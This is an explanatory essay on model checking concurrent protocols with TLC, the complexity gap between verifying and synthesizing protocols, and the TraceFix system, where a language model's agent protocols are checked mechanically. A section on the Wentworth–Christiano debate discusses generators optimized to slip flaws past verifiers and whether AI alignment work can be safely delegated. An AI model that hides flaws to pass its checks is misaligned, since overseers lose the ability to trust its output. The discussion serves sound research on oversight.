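# Why concurrent protocols are easier to check than to generate, and what follows for code generation with a checker

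## Concurrent protocols and how a model checker examines them

A concurrent protocol is a set of rules for how processes running at the same time take locks, send messages and stop. A process can be a thread in a program, a server in a network, a processor with its own cache, or anything else that works through its own instructions at its own pace. Databases, operating systems and multiprocessor chips depend on such protocols, and engineers have found them hard to get right since Edsger Dijkstra published the first concurrent algorithm in 1965. They are hard because nobody controls the order in which the steps of different processes occur. Each possible order is called an interleaving, and a protocol is correct only if it behaves properly under every interleaving.

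*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes protocols for teams of AI agents and a separate program checks them. The design is based on the premise that "generating a correct concurrent protocol is hard, but checking one is mechanical." Mechanical here means that a fixed procedure gives the answer without any insight into the design. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) argued that a program could "mechanically determine" whether a system with finitely many states meets its specification, the precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Before model checking, being certain of this usually required a proof by hand. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, recalls that such proofs took ingenuity and could run to several pages for a very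 short program. Model checking, which Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France developed independently in the early 1980s, replaces the proof with a search, so checking a protocol no longer takes ingenuity, although inventing one still does.

A model checker searches through states. A state records the position each process has reached, the value of every variable, the holder of every lock and the contents of every message queue at one moment. A run is a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before by a single step. Specifications contain two kinds of requirement. A safety property forbids something bad, such as two processes holding one lock. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request being served. Protocols need both, because a protocol in which no process ever does anything satisfies nearly every safety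 property. Deadlock is a state in which unfinished processes wait on one another and none can move. A checker can handle deadlock alongside safety properties, even though it looks like a failure of progress, because a single state is enough to reveal it.

### Two processes and two locks

Two processes, P and Q, share two locks, A and B. P takes A, then B, then releases B, then A. Q takes B, then A, then releases A, then B. Belton, Brooks and colleagues (2019) call this example the "Swiss flag" in *Towards Directed Collapsibility*, because the forbidden states form a cross on a square grid. The example is the two-person case of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbors at a round table must share chopsticks.

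Each process has five positions, from 0 (not started) to 4 (finished), which makes 25 pairs of positions. Each number in the table is the number of steps needed to reach that pair from the start.

| | Q at 0 (no lock) | Q at 1 (B) | Q at 2 (B and A) | Q at 3 (B) | Q at 4 (no lock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P at 0 (no lock)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **P at 1 (A)** | 1 | 2, deadlock | forbidden | 4 | 5 |
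| **P at 2 (A and B)** | 2 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | 6 |
| **P at 3 (A)** | 3 | 4 | forbidden | unreachable | 7 |
| **P at 4 (no lock)** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

P holds lock A at positions 1, 2 and 3, and Q holds it only at position 2, so lock A rules out three pairs of positions. Lock B also rules out three, with the roles of P and Q swapped. Both locks rule out the pair (2, 2), so together they rule out five pairs and leave 20.

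One of those 20 states, (3, 3), can never occur. There, P has released B and still holds A, while Q has released A and still holds B. The system could reach it only from (2, 3) or (3, 2), and both are forbidden. That leaves 19 reachable states. In 18 of them, either some process can move or both have finished. The exception is (1, 1), where P holds A and waits for B while Q holds B and waits for A. The system can get there from the start in two steps, with P taking A and Q taking B.

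Tracing every path through the table gives only six complete runs. Four finish, and two end in the deadlock. A test in which P happens to finish before Q starts will pass however often the tester repeats it.

If Q is changed so that it also takes A before B and releases B before A, both processes hold A at positions 1, 2 and 3. The nine forbidden pairs are therefore all the states in which both processes are partway through. The other 16 states are all reachable. In each of them, at least one process holds no lock and so cannot block the other, and the only state without a next step is (4, 4), where both have finished. The change reduces concurrency a little, since only two runs remain: all of P and then all of Q, or the reverse. Checking the 16 states confirms that a single agreed lock order works, but the idea of using one has to come from elsewhere.

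The problem in this small example also appeared in a protocol that a language model wrote for Xia and colleagues. A software developer agent could hold a code repository while waiting for a build server, and a test-running agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository.

### Writing a protocol down for a checker

A checker needs the protocol in a precise notation, such as TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems that Leslie Lamport designed in the 1990s. A typical TLA+ specification is built around two formulas. One is true of the permitted starting states, and the other is true of the permitted steps, where a step is a pair of states, now and next. For the two-lock example, the starting formula puts both positions at 0. The step formula has eight clauses, one for each thing a process can do. For the original protocol, the first clause is true of a step if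 P is at 0 and Q is not at 2 in the current state, and P is at 1 and Q has not moved in the next state. A protocol can also be written in PlusCal, which is closer to ordinary program code, and then translated automatically into TLA+. The model checker TLC reads the TLA+ specification.

Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, introduced TLC for specifications that usually have infinitely many states, because they allow any number of processors and message queues of any length. The user therefore picks a finite instance, which in their illustration has three processors and at most three messages in each queue. The check is exhaustive within these limits but shows nothing about behavior outside them. TLC stops exploring beyond any state that exceeds the queue limit, so an error further on stays hidden. Xia and colleagues instead make the queue limit one of the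 properties to check. With their default limit of three, TLC reports a fourth message in a queue as a violation.

### The search, step by step

TLC keeps a queue of states whose successors it has not yet computed and a table of all the states it has found. Each entry in the table points back to the state that led to it. Yu and colleagues give the full procedure, which is outlined below.

1. Generate every starting state, test it against the safety properties, and put it in the queue and the table.
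2. Take the state at the front of the queue.
3. Compute its successors, meaning every state that one permitted step can produce. If it has none, report a deadlock.
4. Look up each successor in the table. If it is new, test it against the safety properties and report any violation. If it passes, add it to the table with a pointer to its predecessor and, provided it lies within the bounds, put it at the back of the queue.
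5. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

An empty queue means that TLC has covered every state reachable within the bounds and found no violation. After a report, TLC follows the pointers back to a starting state and prints the path in forward order. That path is the counterexample. (A PlusCal translation lets a finished system repeat its last state for ever, so that TLC does not mistake ordinary termination for deadlock.)

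If TLC lists P's moves before Q's, it finds the deadlock in the faulty two-lock protocol at the fifth state it takes from the queue. It takes (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0), then (1, 1), which has no successor. By then the table holds seven states. The pointers lead back from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and then to the start, so in the counterexample P takes A and then Q takes B. On the repaired protocol, TLC examines all 16 states and stops. The procedure never depends on what the locks protect or why the designer chose that order.

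The queue also keeps the counterexample short. A state enters the queue only when TLC processes one of its predecessors, so the search is breadth-first: all states one step from the start enter before any state two steps away, and so on. TLC therefore first reaches each state by a shortest route, which the pointers record, and no run shorter than the counterexample ends in a violation of the same kind. This helps someone repairing the protocol, because the trace contains no detours. Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC runs with a single worker thread, because several workers taking states from one queue can get slightly out of order. Xia and colleagues call their counterexamples minimal but ran TLC with twelve workers, so some of their traces may be a little longer than necessary.

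TLC may also fail to check every state, because its table saves space by storing a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already visited and skips it, along with anything reachable only through it. Assuming that fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any such clash is about one in 600,000 among 7.7 million states, the largest space in the TraceFix benchmark, and about 2 percent among 900 million. For protocols of ordinary size, this risk is negligible compared with the risk of choosing the bounds badly.

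Checking liveness takes more than this loop, because no single state violates it. Suppose that in the repaired protocol, P returns to position 0 after releasing A and repeats this forever. The processes never hold the same lock at once and never deadlock, but P may retake A each time before Q gets it. To detect this, a checker has to find a cycle of states that a run can follow endlessly while Q keeps waiting, and it needs assumptions about scheduling to decide which endless runs to consider. The first version of TLC could not do this. In *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, Lamport, Matthews and colleagues describe a later version that can, but they warn that the graph it builds to do so can easily grow too large. Xia and colleagues leave liveness out. Their agents' protocols contain loops that may legitimately never end, such as one in which a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft.

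### Why states and not schedules

It would be natural to suppose that a checker tries every interleaving. For most protocols that would be hopeless. Let two processes run ten steps each and share nothing. An interleaving is then a choice of which 10 of the 20 time slots go to the first process, and there are

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

such choices. But each process has only 11 positions, counting the start, so there are at most 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of positions. All 184,756 interleavings are paths through the same 121 states. With a third ten-step process the number of interleavings rises to about 5.6 trillion, and the number of states to 1,331.

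A model checker needs to visit each state only once, because what can happen next depends only on the present state. If two interleavings reach the same state, they have the same possible continuations, so any error that can follow one can also follow the other. This is why the state must include every variable and queue, and why real protocols usually have more states than pairs of positions. Belton and colleagues group runs even more coarsely. In the two-lock example, they treat all finishing runs in which P uses the shared locks first as equivalent, and likewise all those in which Q does. Checking one run from each group is enough to verify that group.

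### State explosion

The number of states grows from 11 to 121 to 1,331 as processes are added, which is far slower than the growth in interleavings but still exponential. With *n* processes of *m* positions each, there can be *mⁿ* combinations, so ten of the ten-step processes, with 11 positions each, would have about 26 billion. Data also multiplies the states, since a counter of *n* bits has 2ⁿ values. Clarke titled his part of the Turing lecture "My 27-Year Quest to Conquer the State Explosion Problem". Clarke and colleagues describe remedies such as using formulas to represent whole sets of states, and merging states that differ only in which of several identical processes does what. These help enormously on many real systems, but in the worst case the explosion is unavoidable.

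The TraceFix benchmark shows this growth in actual protocols. In some of its tasks, agents share only locks, with as many locks as agents. In one family of these, TLC found 525 states for three agents, about 33,000 for five and 2.1 million for seven, roughly an eightfold increase per added agent. For the dining philosophers, the counts were 336, 17,000 and 867,000, about a sevenfold increase per philosopher. Messages also increase the number of states. The largest protocol, with seven agents, six locks and 17 message channels, had 7.7 million states. TLC finished each of the benchmark's final protocols in under a minute, but if the factor of eight held, ten agents sharing only locks would mean about a billion states, and thirteen would mean more than 500 billion.

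Engineers met this limit in the late 1990s, when a team used TLC to check the cache-coherence protocol of the Alpha 21364 processor, the rules that keep several processors' copies of memory consistent. Lamport and colleagues report that the largest instance TLC could feasibly check had three processors, one cache line and two data values. It had about 12 million states, and the run originally took several days. TLC now checks 7.7 million states of a different protocol in 45 seconds, so it can handle considerably larger instances, but each added processor still multiplies the work.

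Checking a protocol with three processors can miss bugs that appear only with more. Before TLC existed, Lamport and colleagues spent about seven months on proofs by hand for the earlier Alpha 21264 protocol and found one genuine bug, a wrong entry in a table. The simplest run that exposes it needs four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. They judged that an instance of that size had too many states for any model checker to search exhaustively, and that only a proof could have found the error.

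## What complexity theory says about checking and constructing protocols

A table of 16 states was enough to check the repaired two-lock protocol. To find out whether checking is easier than constructing in general, we can use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs on the hardest inputs.

Most of the theorems concern specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula describes a run, using ordinary statements about single states together with operators for "next", "until", "always" (written □) and "eventually" (◇). A standard example is an arbiter, a component that shares a bus between two clients. Client 1 raises a request R₁ and waits for a grant G₁, and client 2 does the same with R₂ and G₂. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, specify the arbiter with three formulas:

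$$\Box(\neg G_1 \lor \neg G_2), \qquad \Box(R_1 \to \Diamond G_1), \qquad \Box(R_2 \to \Diamond G_2)$$

The first is a safety property, which requires that the two clients never hold a grant at the same time. The other two are liveness properties, which together require that every request eventually gets a grant.

The results in this section use five complexity classes. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if some algorithm solves it with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the algorithm takes exponential time. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. A problem is complete for a class if it is among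 the hardest in that class. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers correctly on every input, however long it runs.

| Task | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Check a finite model, listed state by state, against a formula | proportional to the model's size, exponential in the formula's length |
| Check a concurrent program, supplied as text | PSPACE-complete |
| Construct a system that nothing outside can influence | PSPACE-complete |
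| Construct one process that must cope with every input | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Construct a line of processes, only the first of which hears from outside | decidable, with roughly one more exponential per process |
| Construct two processes with separate inputs | undecidable |
| Construct processes with at most a given number of states | decidable, by guessing and checking |

### The cost of checking

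To check a model M against an LTL formula φ, a checker first translates the negation of φ into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if it can pass through marked states infinitely often. For the arbiter, the automaton stays in its first state until a request from client 1. At any such request, it can move to a marked state, where it can stay only as long as no grant follows. The checker pairs every state of M with every state of the automaton and looks for a reachable cycle through a marked state, because such a cycle gives a run of M that violates φ.

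The automaton can have exponentially many states in the length of φ, and searching the graph of pairs takes time proportional to its size. The total is therefore

$$|M| \cdot 2^{O(|\varphi|)}$$

The exponential factor is seldom the main difficulty, because people usually check short formulas. Finkbeiner and Klein's automaton for the arbiter has four states.

The size of M is a bigger problem, because a program's text can be exponentially shorter than the list of its states, as Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012) point out in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*. An *n*-bit counter is an example. Relative to the length of the text, even deciding whether a concurrent program can reach a particular bad state is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can follow a path by guessing each next step and remembering only the current state, and Walter Savitch's 1970 theorem shows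 how to replace the guesses with a systematic search that still uses polynomial memory. The problem is as hard as any in PSPACE because *n* small processes can simulate a computer with *n* memory cells. Each process stores one cell, and a message to a neighbor moves the computer's read-write head to that neighbor's cell. The program can then reach a "halted" state exactly when the computation halts.

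So the checking that Xia and colleagues call mechanical can still take a lot of time or memory. TLC's table of visited states saves time, but in the worst case it needs far more than polynomial memory. All these results assume a fixed number of processes, since checking a protocol for an arbitrary number of processes can be undecidable.

### One process and its environment

The construction problem dates from 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method for building circuits from logical specifications. A process receives an input in every round, forever, and must respond with an output before the next input arrives. Given a specification, the task is to construct a finite-state process that satisfies it for every sequence of inputs, or to report that none exists. The environment is everything the process does not control, which for a protocol includes the clients, the network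 and the scheduler that decides which process runs next.

A process must choose its outputs without knowing future inputs, so it may be unable to meet a specification even when every input sequence has a matching output sequence. *Control and Synthesis, from a Distributed Perspective* (Muscholl, 2018) gives the example "the output is 1 iff some future input is 1". Church's problem is therefore a game in which the environment picks inputs and the process picks outputs. Büchi and Landweber showed in 1969 that an algorithm can always determine who wins and, if the process does, construct a winning strategy with finite memory.

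*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) shows that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL. One exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, as in checking. The other comes from making that automaton deterministic, which is necessary because it guesses about the future. A checker can try every guess, because M already fixes how the system behaves, but a process has to act before anyone knows which guess is right. The algorithm must therefore first build a deterministic automaton that tracks all the guesses at once. If each translation raised 2 to the power of its input's size, a formula of length 10 would give about 1,000 states after the first and about 10³⁰⁸ after the second.

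Finkbeiner and Klein question whether it is fair to compare the complexity of synthesis with that of checking. Synthesis has such high complexity because some short formulas have only enormous implementations. The size of the implementation counts as part of the input when checking, but not in synthesis, where the implementation is the output. This is a good objection to comparing the two complexity classes directly, because an arbiter with 10³⁰⁰ states would also be infeasible to check. But the doubly exponential bound also applies to deciding whether an implementation exists, where the algorithm only has to answer yes or no.

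### Two processes that see different things

Methods from the early 1980s for synthesizing concurrent programs produced a single program and then split it into parts. Pnueli and Rosner, in a passage that Muscholl quotes, called this "particularly embarrassing" for problems such as mutual exclusion, which only make sense for separate processes. In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (1990), they found that synthesizing the separate processes directly is undecidable, even for two processes, if each receives an input that the other cannot see.

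An example of Muscholl's shows how a specification can exploit this. Two processes work in lockstep. Each receives "wait" signals for a number of rounds that the environment chooses separately for each of them, and then outputs some number of ticks. The specification has three clauses:

- A process that does not wait at all outputs no ticks.
- If both waits end in the same round, the processes output equally many ticks.
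- If the second process waits one round longer than the first, it outputs one tick more.

A finite automaton can check these clauses by reading the two outputs together. The last ticks must fall in the same round when the waits are equal, and two rounds apart when the second wait is one round longer.

Let *pₙ* and *qₙ* be the numbers of ticks the first and second processes output after waiting *n* rounds. Neither process knows how long the other waited, so each number can depend only on the process's own wait. The clauses then require *p*₀ = *q*₀ = 0, *pₙ* = *qₙ* and *qₙ*₊₁ = *pₙ* + 1, which force both numbers to equal *n*. Each process must therefore count its own wait, however long, and no finite-state process can do that. If the second process could also see the first one's input, the problem would have an easy solution. The first process would never tick, and the second would tick once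 whenever its wait was exactly one round longer than the first's.

Finkbeiner and Schewe's *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* uses the same kind of blindness to force both processes to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. A configuration of the machine consists of its internal state, the contents of its tape and the position of the head that reads the tape. For any machine, the proof constructs a specification that works as follows.

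1. The environment sends each process a start signal at a time of its choosing. Neither process sees the other's signal.
2. After its signal, each process prints a sequence of configurations, symbol by symbol, beginning with the machine's first two.
3. If the processes start printing two configurations at the same moment, and one is the machine's correct next step after the other, then the next two configurations they print must be related in the same way. A finite automaton can check this as the symbols appear, because one step of the machine changes the tape only near the head.
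4. Both processes must eventually print the symbol for "halted".

If a process prints the first *i* configurations correctly and then makes a mistake, the environment could have started the other process so that it printed configuration *i* − 1 while the first printed configuration *i*. The mistake would then violate the third rule. Since neither process can observe the delay, both must print the true computation every time. A finite-state solution therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. This argument fails with a single process, because comparing each configuration with the next would require storing a whole configuration, which can outgrow any fixed memory.

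### Which arrangements remain decidable

Finkbeiner and Schewe also determined which arrangements of processes avoid this problem. They define an information fork as a pair of processes that receive information from the environment, where neither can fully deduce what the other has received. For processes that run in lockstep, synthesis is decidable if and only if the arrangement has no information fork, and a fast algorithm can test for one.

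There is no fork in a one-way ring or in a pipeline, where each process sends messages only to the next and only the first receives input from the environment. Constructing a protocol for a two-way ring is decidable with four processes and undecidable with five. The five-process problem becomes decidable if a designer supplies the program for a suitable one of the processes. Completing a partly written protocol can therefore be decidable even when constructing the whole protocol is undecidable.

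Decidable does not mean affordable. The algorithm ranks the processes by how much they know and eliminates them one at a time, starting with the best informed, and each elimination can add an exponential. Better algorithms cannot avoid this growth entirely. Schewe and Finkbeiner, in *Bounded Synthesis*, cite a result of Rosner's that a short formula of size *n* about *m* processes can rule out every implementation with fewer states than a tower of *m* exponentials. With *n* and *m* both equal to 3, the tower is

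$$2^{2^{2^3}} = 2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$$

The processes in real protocols usually run at their own pace, and *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) notes that synthesis is then undecidable for any arrangement with more than one process to construct. Designers also often want every process to run the same program. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) proves that this requirement makes synthesis undecidable even for some arrangements without forks. Restricting the specification language can help. According to *Distributed Synthesis* (2013), synthesis is decidable for every arrangement if specifications are limited to a fragment of LTL that omits the "next" operator and allows only certain simple assumptions and guarantees, though the best known algorithms are still exponential.

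Synthesis can remain undecidable even when processes tell each other everything they know, if messages can get lost. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two processes that send each other their complete histories in every round, with at least one of the two messages always arriving. The problem is undecidable because a sender may not know whether its latest message got through. Each round has three possible outcomes, so after *r* rounds there are 3ʳ possible delivery histories. The proof encodes the counters of a simple computer in this growing uncertainty and doesn't need separate inputs. The paper also shows that, for any pattern of message loss that a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable exactly when the processes can repeatedly reach agreement within a bounded number of rounds.

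### Where the gap comes from

Constructing a system that satisfies φ has the same complexity as checking one if there is no environment and every process sees everything. Both tasks are then PSPACE-complete. Construction only requires finding a single run that satisfies φ, since a system that replays this run is a solution. This is the satisfiability problem for LTL, and a model checker can solve it. The user supplies a model that permits every possible run and checks it against the negation of φ. If any run satisfies φ, the checker returns one as a counterexample.

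When the environment never has a choice, it makes no difference that each process sees only part of the system. Mohalik and Walukiewicz prove in *Distributed Games* that in this case any joint solution can be divided among the processes. Only one run can occur, so each process can carry out its part without seeing the rest of the system. In the faulty two-lock protocol, deadlock is possible because the scheduler can switch between P and Q. If the schedule were fixed so that P finished before Q started, any lock order would be safe.

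This closed case is too simple to describe real protocols, but it helps show where the gap between checking and construction arises. Adding an environment raises the complexity of construction from PSPACE to 2EXPTIME. Hiding some inputs from a single process does not raise it further, as Finkbeiner points out in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*. Construction becomes undecidable when two processes each have information that the other cannot derive.

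In the closed case, checking and construction have the same complexity partly because the specifications are written in LTL. In CTL, a related logic that describes branching futures instead of single runs, checking a listed model takes polynomial time while satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete, so construction is harder than checking even without an environment.

### Limiting the size of the solution

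Schewe and Finkbeiner doubt that anyone would want the huge implementations behind the lower bounds, which might not fit in the available memory. They propose bounded synthesis, in which the user limits the number of states in advance. This leaves finitely many candidates, so the problem is decidable whenever the corresponding checking problem is, as Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2018) note in *Encodings of Bounded Synthesis*. Bounded synthesis works for any arrangement of processes, including those with information forks.

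The arbiter example shows how much larger the number of candidates can be than the number of steps needed to check one. In each state, a single-process arbiter can receive four combinations of requests, and for each it outputs one of four combinations of grants and moves to a next state. With *n* states, there are (4*n*)⁴ⁿ possible transition tables, or about 17 million for two states and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for four. Checking one four-state candidate requires examining at most 16 pairs of arbiter and automaton states.

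Schewe and Finkbeiner turn the problem into a large logical formula whose unknowns are the entries of the table, rather than trying the candidates one by one. They pass the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make it true. The unknowns also include a number for each reachable pair of system and automaton states. This number must not fall on any step, and it must rise whenever the automaton enters a marked state. No such numbering can exist if a cycle passes through a marked state, because the number would have to keep rising around the cycle. A valid numbering therefore certifies that the candidate is correct, and the solver searches for the candidate and its certificate together. When there are several processes, further constraints make each process react the same way to histories it cannot tell apart.

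If the bound is too low, the user can raise it and try again. Repeating this finds a solution whenever a finite-state one exists, but otherwise it can run forever. The problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can calculate in general how high the bound needs to go. If one could, searching up to that bound would decide the problem.

### Comparison with P versus NP

For a fixed formula, bounded synthesis is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A listed machine with *n* states is a short proof that a solution of that size exists, and a checker can verify it in time polynomial in *n*. If P equaled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could construct such machines without trying them all.

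The broader asymmetry does not depend on P versus NP. Problems in NP must have short proofs for their "yes" answers, while the size of the smallest solution to a synthesis problem can be doubly exponential in the size of the specification, or have no computable limit. Checking program text is also PSPACE-complete, and most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than anything in NP. The gap for a single process has been proved. Everything in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME, and the time hierarchy theorem shows that EXPTIME is strictly smaller than 2EXPTIME. Synthesis from LTL would therefore remain harder than checking even if P equaled NP, and the undecidable cases would remain undecidable.

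When the solution must be a short program, though, finding one is in PSPACE, just as checking one is, so the asymmetry disappears from the classification. Fearnley and colleagues observe that an algorithm can guess a short program and check it in polynomial space. Instead of guessing, it can try every short program in turn, reusing the same memory. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits, and that number is the main obstacle in searching for a protocol, but it doesn't affect the classification because PSPACE limits only memory.

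Fearnley and colleagues prove that every satisfiable CTL specification has a short solution if and only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, which would mean that some satisfiable specifications have no short solution. Because this would be hard to prove, the paper suggests that specifications met in practice may well have short solutions. That inference is weak, because specifications without short solutions could be common even if it is hard to prove that any exist.

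### What the worst case leaves open

Actual specifications provide better evidence. Finkbeiner reports that specifications with solutions often have reasonably small ones. In 2007, researchers synthesized an arbiter for AMBA AHB, an industrial standard for communication within chips, from four assumptions and eleven guarantees. It handled up to three devices competing for the bus, and later work reached the full 16. For one component of this design, Finkbeiner and Klein found that bounded synthesis needed only seven states, compared with 14 for the classic game-based method.

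An undecidable arrangement can have easy instances. Schewe and Finkbeiner's standard example of an information fork is an arbiter made of two processes, each of which sees only its own client's requests. Yet the specification has a simple solution. The first process issues a grant in every odd round and the second in every even round, regardless of requests. Finkbeiner and Klein found the same strategy when they searched for the smallest single-process arbiter. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every specification, but the proof relies on specifications that encode Turing machines, which a designer of a lock manager has no reason to write.

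The same caution applies to checking. Checking a protocol given as program text is PSPACE-complete, yet TLC finished checking each of the final protocols in the TraceFix benchmark in under a minute. The theorems therefore don't establish how much harder an ordinary protocol is to construct than to check, which has to be measured.

The lower bounds apply to algorithms that must answer correctly for every formula, so they show even less about a generator that has seen many protocols. A language model that has read many lock managers might reproduce a suitable design at the first attempt, without searching, and the theorems don't limit how often it succeeds on the specifications people actually write. It can also be wrong sometimes if a checker examines its answers. Undecidability still matters when a specification has no solution, because the checker then rejects every candidate and no general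 method can determine whether the generator should keep trying or give up.

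## Where checking a protocol stops being mechanical

Undecidability can also make checking harder than generating. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Writing a program that halts is trivial, since an empty program halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks people expect checking to be easier than generating because they have NP in mind, and NP is defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

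### Sending back what the checker cannot follow

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments with an analogy. Someone who has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but whoever requested the pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that halts only if arithmetic contains a contradiction, can reject it and ask for another.

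Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from adversaries. A verifier has to work on every input, and a generator optimized to get past it will search for the inputs on which it fails. Christiano granted that a program can hide a flaw, but he expected that someone else could point it out and that he would then recognize it. He asked for counterexamples. Wentworth replied that a lack of known counterexamples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them. He suggested looking at contests for obfuscated C code. Christiano had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and he reported that lay readers can recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone points them out. Another commenter objected that finding and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none remain.

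The halting example refutes the slogan as a general law. But it compares two unlike tasks, since the generator may pick one convenient program while the verifier has to handle all of them. Christiano's reply shows that a user who is free to refuse candidates never has to handle every program. One commenter suggested accepting only programs with no loops or recursive calls. An adversary can't make this rule accept a program that runs forever, and can at most waste time with programs that the rule rejects.

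So Wentworth's rejoinder applies to checkers that sometimes accept bad candidates. These include human reviewers, and bounded checks when people assume the results hold for larger systems. TLC, run with three processes, will approve a lock that works for three but fails with four, whether the flaw is accidental or deliberate. The main concern with a checker that never accepts bad candidates is how many good ones it rejects. The rule against loops would reject nearly every useful protocol, because servers are supposed to keep running.

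Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) because it bears on whether people can safely delegate alignment research to AI. He argued that buyers routinely miss important defects in ordinary goods, such as a desk and chair that slowly cause a sore neck. A commenter objected that this is evidence against verification being easy, but not against it being easier than generation. Likewise, checking a concurrent program is hard (PSPACE-complete), but constructing one from a specification can be much harder.

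### Infinitely many states

A lock manager should work however many clients connect to it. Checking a protocol for every number of processes at once is called parameterized verification, and Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that it is undecidable in general. The proof can reuse the construction behind PSPACE-completeness, in which *n* small processes simulate a computer with *n* memory cells. If the computation needs more than *n* cells, the simulation stops without a result. Since a computation that halts uses only finitely many cells, the protocol reaches its "halted" state for some number of processes if and only if the computation halts. An algorithm that decided whether the protocol avoids that state at every size would therefore solve the halting problem.

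Checking a protocol with three processes, then four, then five will eventually expose any safety violation, provided each instance is finite and the user has enough time. But in general, no number of these checks can prove that the protocol has no safety violations.

Writing a protocol that works for any number of processes can be easy, though. One way is to number the locks and let each process request only locks with higher numbers than those it already holds. If some processes were deadlocked, each would be waiting for a lock that another of them holds. The process holding the highest-numbered lock in the group would then be waiting for a still higher one, which no process in the group can hold. So deadlock is impossible for any number of processes. This is a realistic example of Wentworth's asymmetry. A designer can produce one correct protocol with a short argument, although no algorithm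 can decide whether any given protocol is correct.

Data can make the number of states infinite even when the number of processes is fixed. In Leslie Lamport's Bakery algorithm of 1974, a process that wants to enter a critical section (code that only one process may execute at a time) reads every process's ticket number and takes a ticket one higher than the largest it saw. It then waits for every process with a smaller ticket. Because reading the numbers and taking a ticket are separate steps, two processes can take the same number, so the algorithm breaks ties by process number. Goel, Merz and Sakallah point out in *Towards an Automatic Proof of the Bakery Algorithm* that ticket numbers can grow without bound. If the processes keep overlapping, the numbering never restarts, and TLC's queue of unexplored states never empties.

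Checking can also become undecidable when processes communicate through message queues. Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo showed in 1983 that two finite-state processes can simulate a Turing machine if their queues have no length limit. The processes use the messages in transit as the machine's tape, recirculating them and rewriting symbols as they pass. Parosh Abdulla and Bengt Jonsson showed in 1993 that if the queues may lose messages at any time, it becomes possible to decide whether such a system can reach a bad state, because the processes can no longer use the queues as reliable memory. In the theorem of Bollig and colleagues, by contrast, message loss made construction undecidable.

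TraceFix avoids these problems by fixing the team of agents and limiting the queues, so its check covers the whole system that will run.

### Progress and fairness

Liveness adds another difficulty, because the verdict depends on assumptions about the scheduler. In one endless run of the repaired two-lock protocol, P keeps retaking lock A while Q waits. Weak fairness is the assumption that a step which stays possible from some moment on must eventually occur. It does not guarantee that Q gets the lock, because Q's step becomes impossible each time P takes A. Strong fairness is the assumption that a step which becomes possible infinitely often must eventually occur, so it does guarantee that Q gets the lock.

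A checker can apply either assumption to a finite model, but someone has to know which one the real lock satisfies, and the state graph doesn't contain that information.

When a protocol has infinitely many states, a checker can fail even to find an error. A safety violation occurs in a finite run, so a systematic search eventually reaches it. A run in which one process starves is infinite, and if ticket numbers keep growing, it may never visit the same state twice, so the checker has no cycle to find. David Harel showed in 1986 that even a hypothetical device for solving the halting problem would not be enough to decide whether programs terminate under fairness assumptions.

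### Recorded histories

Sometimes a tester has no model of the system, only a record of what each process read and wrote. The tester wants to know whether the system was sequentially consistent, meaning that it behaved as if it had performed the operations one at a time, with each process's operations in their original order.

Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 0. P writes 1 to *x* and then reads 0 from *y*, while Q writes 1 to *y* and then reads 0 from *x*. P's read must come before Q's write, or it would have returned 1. Q's write comes before Q's read, which must come before P's write for the same reason. But P's write comes before P's read, so P's read would have to come before itself. No order of the four operations is therefore consistent with this history. Real processors produce it when they delay writes in a buffer.

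Phillip Gibbons and Ephraim Korach proved that deciding the question for an arbitrary history is NP-complete. A checker can merge partially built orderings that reach the same position in each process and leave the same memory contents, much as TLC merges interleavings. This keeps the work polynomial if the numbers of processes and memory locations are fixed, but not if they grow with the history.

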